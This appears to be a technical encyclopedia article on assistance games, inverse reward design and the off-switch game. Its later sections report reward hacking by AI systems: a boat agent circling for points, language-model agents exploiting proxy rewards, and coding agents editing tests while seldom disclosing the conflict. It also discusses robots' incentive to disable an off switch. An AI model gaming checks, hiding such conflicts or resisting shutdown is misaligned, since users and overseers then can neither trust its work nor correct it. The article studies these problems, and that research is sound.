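# Inverse Reward Design, the Off-Switch Game and Incomplete Objectives

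## Incomplete objectives and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the off-switch game and inverse reward design are mathematical models of how a machine should act when the goal its designer wrote down may be incomplete. All three start from engineers' common practice of giving a learning system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The system tries to make the total of these numbers as large as possible, even in situations that nobody thought about and where the rule is wrong.

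In a well-known case, researchers at OpenAI trained a system on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a system that scored well would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the system instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

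The learning algorithm worked correctly here, and the problem came from the difference between two reward functions. The score was the proxy reward, which the designers supplied. The true reward, which the machine never observes, would have expressed what they wanted, roughly that the boat should finish quickly and ahead of the others. Misspecification means an error in what the machine receives or assumes. It can be a wrong reward, as with the boat, or a wrong assumption about the people the machine deals with.

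Lawyers and economists have a similar problem with agreements between people. An incomplete contract does not specify what should happen in every contingency. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give this example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* and argue that wrong rewards are as routine as incomplete contracts and about as hard to avoid. Theirs is the last of four connected papers. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. Two papers followed in 2017, the first on when a machine would let a person switch it off and the second on inferring a designer's intent from the reward the designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell wrote the fourth with the legal scholar and economist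 Gillian Hadfield.

### A game with one hidden parameter

All of these models build on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. In an ordinary MDP the reward function is given, and the agent only has to work out how to act.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot (in this literature, any artificial agent) watches a person act, assumes that she acts optimally or nearly so, and infers which reward function would explain her behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in this as a way of giving a robot the right goal. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's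 aim to maximise the person's reward. The second fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), makes the human a player. Later authors usually call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

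- a set of world states S, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the chances of reaching each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the human wants;
- a single reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value both players receive;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

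The game starts with a first state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, so P₀ serves as the robot's prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. At every step the players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and earn the same reward. The human's actions are evidence about θ, which the robot uses to update its prior to a posterior.

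Each player's policy in this game can depend on the full history of states and actions, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The history does not include rewards, so the robot receives them without observing them. If it could observe them, it would have a second way to learn θ. Because both players receive the same payoff, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, so neither teaching nor learning has to be added as a separate goal.

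Planning for two players who see different things is normally very hard. Known algorithms for the general problem take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL is easier, using an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, a table that lists what to do for each possible θ. This leaves a single decision maker with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The number of states in the POMDP is the number of world states times the number of possible θ, and the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the original game.

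The robot therefore needs to track only its belief about θ, which is its current posterior. The parameter never changes and is the only private information in the game, so the past can affect the robot's decisions only through the current state, which the robot can see, and through what the human's moves have revealed about θ, which the posterior already contains. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

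### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a two-move game in which a human wants paperclips and staples. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1−θ)q to her. She moves first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot watches her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips. Before she moves, every value of θ is equally likely.

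The robot will get no more evidence, so it does best by acting as if θ equalled the mean of its posterior. For example, if the human made (0,2) whenever θ was below 1/3, then on seeing (0,2) the robot would spread its belief evenly between 0 and 1/3 and act as if θ were 1/6.

Suppose first that the human behaves as IRL assumes and takes the largest immediate reward. She makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. She might make one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, where all three choices tie. A robot that expects this infers an average θ of 1/4 from (0,2) and makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 in expectation against 50 for the mixed batch. From (1,1) it infers that θ = 1/2 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of one kind would then be worth 45.

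If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she loses 0.02 by choosing the mixed pair. But her choice also changes what the robot does next. She gets 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1.

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot replies | Worth later | Total | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 2(1−θ) | (0,90) | 90(1−θ) | 92(1−θ) | 46.92 |
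| (1,1) | 1 | (50,50) | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| (2,0) | 2θ | (90,0) | 90θ | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is the best choice whenever its total, 51, is at least as large as both other totals. The condition 51 ≥ 92(1−θ) gives θ ≥ 41/92, and 51 ≥ 92θ gives θ ≤ 51/92. So she should make one of each for every θ in [41/92, 51/92], roughly 0.446 to 0.554, whereas the IRL expert would do so at only one value of θ. The robot's replies are still optimal when she plays this way, so neither player has a reason to change.

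The example proves that in some games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is to break the assumption on which IRL rests. The gain here is small. Averaged over all θ, the pair's reward rises from 69 with expert play to about 69.27 with teaching. But a robot that knew θ from the start would raise this only to 69.28, so the human's slightly wasteful choice recovers nearly all the reward the pair loses because the robot doesn't know θ.

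### From small grids to Minecraft

The 2016 paper also reports an experiment, now mainly of historical interest, that had no human participants. On a simulated grid, a program playing the human steered for the first half of the game while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and steered by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward functions at random, each a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features of the map. They compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations, which gave up some reward along the path to show the robot the features that mattered under the true θ. In their illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teacher visited both good areas. Teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward the robot lost by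 acting on its own estimate. The robot also did best when it expected a somewhat noisy human, because too many reward functions explained the same path if it expected a perfect one.

At first, larger games were impractical to solve because the coordinator had to consider every possible table assigning a human action to each value of θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such tables at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the need to search through them in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human knows θ, and the algorithm has the robot's planned response to each human action, so it can compute her best action for each θ directly and search only over the robot's actions. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With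 four recipes, the old method ran out of memory. The new method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend in some known way on how good each action is.

The solutions included an unusual form of teaching, in which the human conveyed what she wanted by doing nothing. In one game she wanted either a sandwich or tomato soup. She prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup and waited a turn if she wanted a sandwich. Waiting made no progress on the sandwich, but adding any ingredient might have confused the robot. When she waited, the robot could infer that she wanted a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup.

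In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger assistance game, set in the building game Minecraft. A builder and an assistant can both place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 space, but only the builder sees the plan of the house. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

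The researchers first fixed a model of the human builder, which turned the assistant's problem into a POMDP. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly on it. An assistant that knows nothing about the house mostly places wrong blocks, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing, and the best-tuned version completed about 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero can simulate a board game from its rules, but here the outcome also depends on a hidden goal and on what the human does. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and it uses those predictions in its search. With the same simulated builder, it completed 27 percent of the house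 and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

Human models that treated people as near-optimal planners predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined search with imitation of five people recorded over 18 episodes. Using such a model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their AssistanceZero assistant with two others, trained with methods similar to those commonly used for language models. One predicted the human's next action and acted when confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was further trained to copy an expert human helper. Each built 2 to 3 percent of the house and saved the builder about 5 of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero built 26 percent and saved about 65. The researchers did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual last stage of chatbot training, because moves in Minecraft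 are hard to rate in isolation.

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the copying assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them. This is good evidence that the game can be solved at a useful size. It is weaker evidence about incomplete objectives, because the test houses, though new to the assistant, came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant could always represent what the person wanted and had reason to expect it.

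Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game to language in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose and weigh several readings of an ambiguous request, and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result is worth the trouble to the user. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, against 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking first would gain nothing. The users were simulated, although the assistant's model of them differed from the simulator.

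### The coordination problem

An optimal pair of policies is a pair, and that invites an objection. The sandwich maker's pause tells the robot something only if the robot already takes a pause to mean "sandwich". Nothing in the definition of the game explains how a person and a machine would come to share that code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said so themselves. Their optimal pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and they called the idea of programming both players with a set policy "clearly infeasible in reality". They thought the solutions might still help to train people as teachers, and they left the question of how two independent players arrive at matching policies to later work. (The paperclip game is a mild case, since the human's deviation pays off even against a robot that expects no teaching.)

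*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), an early reply, drew on psychology. It replaced the perfectly rational human with one who usually picks better actions but sometimes errs, and who considers what the robot will infer from her choices. The robot interprets her actions accordingly. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, a human and robot modelled this way cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent under ordinary IRL. With a very erratic human, the figures fell to 29 and 24 percent. Fisac and colleagues also conceded that several codes can be equally good. For example, if a person has a red and a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, pressing blue for red works just as well, provided both sides expect it. They hoped that people and robots would settle on the obvious convention.

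In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined whether a robot should expect people to teach it. They compared the mistake of treating someone who is just doing the task as a teacher with the mistake of treating a teacher as someone who is just doing the task. They proved that the first mistake never turns out better than the second in any game with a common payoff. A literal robot, which assumes the human is just doing the task, is the best partner for a human who is, so replacing it with one that expects teaching cannot help. If the human instead starts to teach the literal robot, the human does at least as well as before, by the definition of teaching. Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did. The literal robot guessed the reward more accurately even when people were trying to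 teach, though in that condition the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, and they found some support for this in the data.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects teaching on different grounds. Suppose a person is building one of two shapes out of blocks. For shape A the next block must go on the side, and for shape B it can go on the side or on top. If a robot using ordinary IRL gives A a prior probability b, seeing a block go on the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1+b), however rational the robot takes the person to be. If b starts below 1/3, the result stays below 1/2 and the robot completes B. It also completes B if she puts the block on top, so a person who wants A cannot stop it with either move. A robot that expects teaching can take the side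 placement as a signal for A, since a teacher who wanted B would have used the top. For one class of games, they prove that a single round of such reasoning, starting from the IRL solution, reaches an optimal pair of policies. In reply to Milli and Dragan, they argue that this robot leaves the person more control over the outcome even when its model of her is inaccurate. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned average payoff and accuracy. The class of games is also a special one, in which a single action can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

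The most general treatment so far lets the players learn their code through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) had a human and an assistant play many rounds, with preferences that may change between rounds, and gave each a learning algorithm to run separately. Over time, these algorithms guarantee the two players at least 1−1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Unlike the 2016 robot, the assistant sees the reward after each round. It can use any of a broad family of standard learning methods, but the human has less freedom. Her algorithm computes a plan for both players and then carries out her half, which is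 still demanding for a person.

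## Inferring the designer's intent from the written reward

In an assistance game, a person reveals what she wants through her actions. Most engineers instead write a reward function and give it to the machine. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as another human action to learn from, rather than as the definition of its goal. Inverse reward design (IRD) means inferring the true reward from the written one, called the proxy reward, and the environment for which the designer wrote it.

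In its main example, "Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects Rob to encounter only grass and dirt, so she tests it on maps with only those and settles on a reward function that works there. Then Rob encounters lava. The function gives lava a value, as it does every situation, but Alice never chose that value. If Rob takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

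The case for IRD is that Alice could notice a mistake in her reward only if it changed Rob's behaviour where she tested it. On a map without lava, a reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so Alice would have been equally satisfied with either. If she wrote the second, that is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Her reward is still good evidence of how much she cares about grass, because a very different weight on grass would have sent Rob along a different path. If Rob knows where Alice tested the reward, it can work out which parts to trust.

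People interpret speech in a similar way. The sentence "some of the apples are red" doesn't imply that some aren't, but someone who hears it usually concludes this, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatics. In one family of models, the listener works out what the speaker probably meant by assuming that the speaker chose words for a literal-minded listener. In IRD, the designer is the speaker, and the literal-minded listener is a robot that just maximises the proxy.

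### The designer model

The model describes each trajectory, or course of behaviour, by its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and a trajectory's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Let w stand for the true weights, and let φ̃ stand for the average feature counts that result when a robot plans with the proxy in the training environment. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ̃, and the model of the designer is

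P(proxy | true w, training environment) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The better the behaviour that a proxy produces in training, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best one available. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the robot's posterior over the true weights:

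P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior. The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. Normalising by this sum compares the proxy she wrote with the alternatives.

An invented example shows why this comparison matters. Suppose Alice can write only two proxies. The first leads Rob along a 6-step dirt path, and the second leads it along a 4-step path that crosses 3 grass cells. Rob considers two possible true rewards, which it initially thinks are equally likely. Both subtract 1 point per step, but one also subtracts 2 points per grass cell. Alice writes the first proxy. The dirt path is worth −6 under both rewards, so w·φ̃ alone can't distinguish them. But the grassy path is worth −10 if she dislikes grass and −4 if she doesn't care. With β = 1, she would write the first proxy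 98 percent of the time if she dislikes grass and 12 percent of the time if she doesn't care, so Rob should now be about 89 percent sure that she dislikes grass. Neither path touches lava, so Rob's belief about lava doesn't change.

The normalising term is also the hardest part to compute. There are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and finding φ̃ for each one means solving another planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies and sums over only those. The second sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Rob works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, with a larger β the more skilled Rob takes her to be. This shortcut is natural because IRD assumes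 that a proxy only conveys which behaviour is good in training.

### Worst-case planning

The posterior leaves Rob uncertain about the reward for lava, but Rob still has to choose a route. Suppose Rob considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. Training had no lava, so the three stay equally likely. Each step subtracts 1 point. A 4-step route crosses one lava cell, and an 8-step detour avoids it.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
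|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises expected reward in effect plans with the average weight. The average here is 0, so Rob crosses the lava, just as it would if it took literally a proxy that ignored lava. Using IRD to represent Rob's uncertainty has not changed its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Under that rule, Rob takes the detour.

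If the unfamiliar cell holds gold instead, Rob has the same evidence and takes the same detour, although the short route is worth +6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The inference identifies what Rob doesn't know, and a separate planning rule makes Rob avoid it, whether it is good or bad. How much Rob avoids depends on the prior. Rob takes the detour only because its prior includes a lava weight below −4. If the prior included only −3, 0 and +3, the worst case for the short route would be −7 and Rob would cross. Rob can't learn which range is right from training without lava.

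Worst-case planning also depends on where the robot's designer sets the zero point of each plausible reward function. This choice doesn't affect a robot that maximises expected reward. Suppose action A beats action B by 5 points under one plausible reward function, and B beats A by 1 point under another. If the designer scores B as zero under both, A's worst case is −1, so the robot picks B. If the designer scores A as zero under both, B's worst case is −5, so the robot picks A, even though its beliefs and options are the same.

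The rule therefore needs a reference point, and the 2017 paper compares three. The first gives the starting state the same value under every set of weights, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the behaviour the proxy produced in training, so an uncertain robot tries to behave similarly. The third compares each trajectory with the others available under the same weights. The second did best in a preliminary test, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The robot was also much more reliable when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took the worst case over a whole route. The whole-route method needs a single sampled set of weights that rates every dangerous kind of cell badly, and a limited sample may not contain one.

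### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with worst-case planning on simulated maps called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the side-effect version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava, which never appeared in training. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the proxy to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Here the robot had two sensors that each reported grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, so the training data didn't show which sensor the reward should rely on. At test, one sensor reported lava as grass and the other reported it as target. This imitates the boat race, where scoring points can go with winning when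 designers choose the reward but not later. A literal robot could head for the false target. The IRD robot assigned equal probability to rewards based on either sensor, so it preferred a target that both sensors reported. In both versions it touched lava less often than the literal robot.

Two harder versions had no lava indicator. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers whose average and spread depended on the terrain, and the simulated designer forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she took 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target and fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers. IRD again kept the robot away from lava, with results close to those of the simple versions. In the other version, she trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target and attached rewards to the labels. This version was much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for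 lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell as a target. IRD also had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that explained behaviour planned with the labels.

These results show that the method can work when nobody has told the robot what to look out for. They are weaker evidence that it would work with real designers, because no person wrote any of the rewards. The measure also can't detect too much caution, since a robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly.

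### When the designer model is wrong

IRD can only find a true reward that is among the hypotheses it considers. The 2017 experiments considered only linear rewards. If the robot had described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of those three numbers would have matched what Alice wanted. The model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but real designers may make the same mistake every time, for example by giving too much weight to whatever is easiest to measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors, and studies with human designers, to later work.

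IRD also makes the more basic assumption that the proxy worked in training. In CoastRunners, OpenAI's researchers chose the score as the reward for the same game in which the boat ended up circling the lagoon. If IRD took that game as the training environment, φ̃ would describe a boat going in circles, and the inference would favour true rewards under which circling is good. To avoid this, the robot would need to know how the researchers expected the boat to behave. The formal definition includes the designer's forecast of the robot's behaviour, but the experiments assume that she correctly expects it to plan almost optimally. IRD is therefore much better suited to a reward that fails in a new environment than to one that has already failed in the training environment.

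### Getting more evidence from the designer

Asking the designer more questions can reduce the remaining uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopper who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only price, and her agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks the job is done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the agent's mistakes never reminded her of them.

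IRD can't recover this preference, because her final reward reveals only that the $7 flight is best. In active IRD, she instead chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to buying the $6 overnight flight and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparisons between bad options can provide much more information than a single choice of the best. Naming the best of ten reward functions has only ten possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, out of more than 3.6 million possible orders.

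The program picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested it with a simulated designer who answered 20 questions, in a task with 100 flights described by 20 features and in a navigation task, and measured regret in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions led to better results than full IRD after as few as five answers, and well-chosen ones did much better still. Answers about simple linear rewards were also enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and still performed badly in new environments. Extra questions don't help much in that case, because the true reward is not among the program's hypotheses.

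Questions to the designer about candidate rewards also can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava, because the designer judges each reward by the behavior it would produce there. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to design training environments that would bring out such features, but a person or program would still have to include them.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) changes the designer's task. Designers normally look for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. With this method, they write a separate reward for each environment. The program treats each reward as independent evidence about a common true reward, multiplies the IRD probabilities, and plans with the average of the posterior.

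Thirty people tried both methods on five grid maps, and 60 others tried them on a simulated robot arm moving near a person and household objects. The participants saw the desired path and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. On average, separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time, led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments, and scored 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. On the grid maps, applying IRD to the single reward each person had written for all the maps also reduced regret, though separate rewards still did better. These results are better evidence for IRD than Lavaland because real people wrote the rewards, but the participants were reproducing a path they had been shown and did not have to decide what they wanted.

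In further studies with grid maps, writing a separate reward for each map helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two or all five, the methods performed about equally. Separate rewards kept regret lower, but they clearly saved time only with five maps, not with three, seven or nine. The method makes rewards easier to write, but it does not make the robot cautious about anything missing from all the maps, because the program plans with the average of the posterior.

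### Proxy rewards in language models

Developers now train language models on proxies too, such as predicted human ratings or automated tests. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small text version of the boat race, in which the proxy rewards crossing arrow tiles and the true reward depends on progress around the track. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over one arrow tile, earning a proxy reward of about 22 but a true reward near 0, compared with a maximum of about 50. The models did not show this gap before training. The prompts did not mention the goal. Telling a larger model to complete laps raised its true reward from −9 to 22 without further training, so information about the designer's intent solved part of the problem in this case.

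Other failures occur even though the model has that information. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks in which four tests agreed with the written specification and a fifth contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted when every test passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of episodes, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95 percent of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27 percent of the time.

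In a follow-up with seven models, the instructions included a further sentence giving the specification priority, and no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes. So the original instructions may have left some doubt about what the user wanted. But an agent that read the tests as IRD reads a proxy would probably have taken the odd test for a mistake, or at least reported it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models that cheated knew that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Rates now vary widely between models. According to reports dated November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs on the reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent, averaged over 25 scenarios.

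Some current remedies limit the damage from a bad proxy without inferring what its designer meant. For example, a chatbot can generate several answers and return the one with the highest proxy score. As the number of answers grows, the true quality of the returned answer often rises and then falls, because it is increasingly likely to be one the proxy overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed HedgeTune, which uses examples with both proxy and true scores to find the turning point and stop there, an approach they call hedging. An IRD robot never sees true scores and must reason from only the proxy and the training environment. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters,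 which they remove after training. In small models, this could even prevent some cheating that the monitors had missed.

IRD's inference would not be enough on its own for models that have already learned what users want. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training that rewards a model for completing its mission and penalises only the safety violations that an imperfect monitor catches. If breaking a rule still earns more reward on average, training can favour models that treat rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of the intentions behind them. An IRD robot uses the proxy only as evidence, because its planner aims at the true reward. Training a language model directly on the proxy does not separate evidence from objective in this way, so the model can learn exactly what its designers meant and still do something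 else.

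## Leaving the decision to a person in the off-switch game

A robot that combines inverse reward design with worst-case planning may avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. The robot could instead tell a person what it is about to do and let her stop it. This works only if the robot leaves its off switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, even without any instinct for survival. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so once someone has switched it off.

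Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single round of play. (The paper circulated in 2016 and appeared at a conference in 2017.) The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- announce the action and wait. The human then lets it proceed, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

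As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both players receive the same payoff. The human knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it. Deference means that the robot waits and lets the human decide. Corrigibility is the broader property of accepting correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, had looked for ways to make a robot indifferent to its off switch, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which the robot would prefer to keep the switch.

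### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the chance that the human lets an action of value U proceed. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. If the robot doesn't wait, it takes the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

If E[U] is positive, the robot would act if it didn't wait for the human, so Δ equals E[−U(1−π(U))]. The human changes the outcome only by stopping the robot, which increases Δ if the action was harmful and decreases it if the action was good. If E[U] is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, so Δ equals E[π(U)U] and the human changes the outcome only by letting the action proceed.

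A rational human approves an action exactly when U is at least 0. She never stops a good action or approves a harmful one, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for a traveller and thinks every value of U from −40 to 60 is equally likely. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the other 40 percent of cases, in which she would have lost 20 on average.

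Asking helps because the traveller's answer reveals whether U is positive. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free information never has a negative expected value. But asking helps only if the answer depends on U. If lightning switched off a waiting assistant 40 percent of the time, regardless of what the traveller wanted, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6.

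A robot that already knows U learns nothing from the human's decision. Waiting for a human who never errs is then only as good as the robot's best alternative, and waiting for one who might err is worse.

### Human error

People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would probably use an off switch badly.

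In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues let the human choose wrongly with some probability and allow the robot any beliefs about U, the action's value to the human. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting is then worth 8 on average. If the human errs at rate ε in both cases, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.9 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.1 × 10ε, or 9 − 10ε. The robot therefore does better to act without asking when the error rate is above 10 percent.

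The same calculation works for other beliefs. Let G be the expected benefit from good actions, counting bad actions as zero, and let L be the expected harm from bad actions, counting good actions as zero. When acting is better than switching off, waiting gains (1−ε)L from the harm the human prevents and loses εG from the good actions she stops. Waiting is therefore better than acting when ε is below L/(L+G).

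| Robot's belief about U | Act | Wait, no errors | Gain | Waiting pays below an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| +10 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

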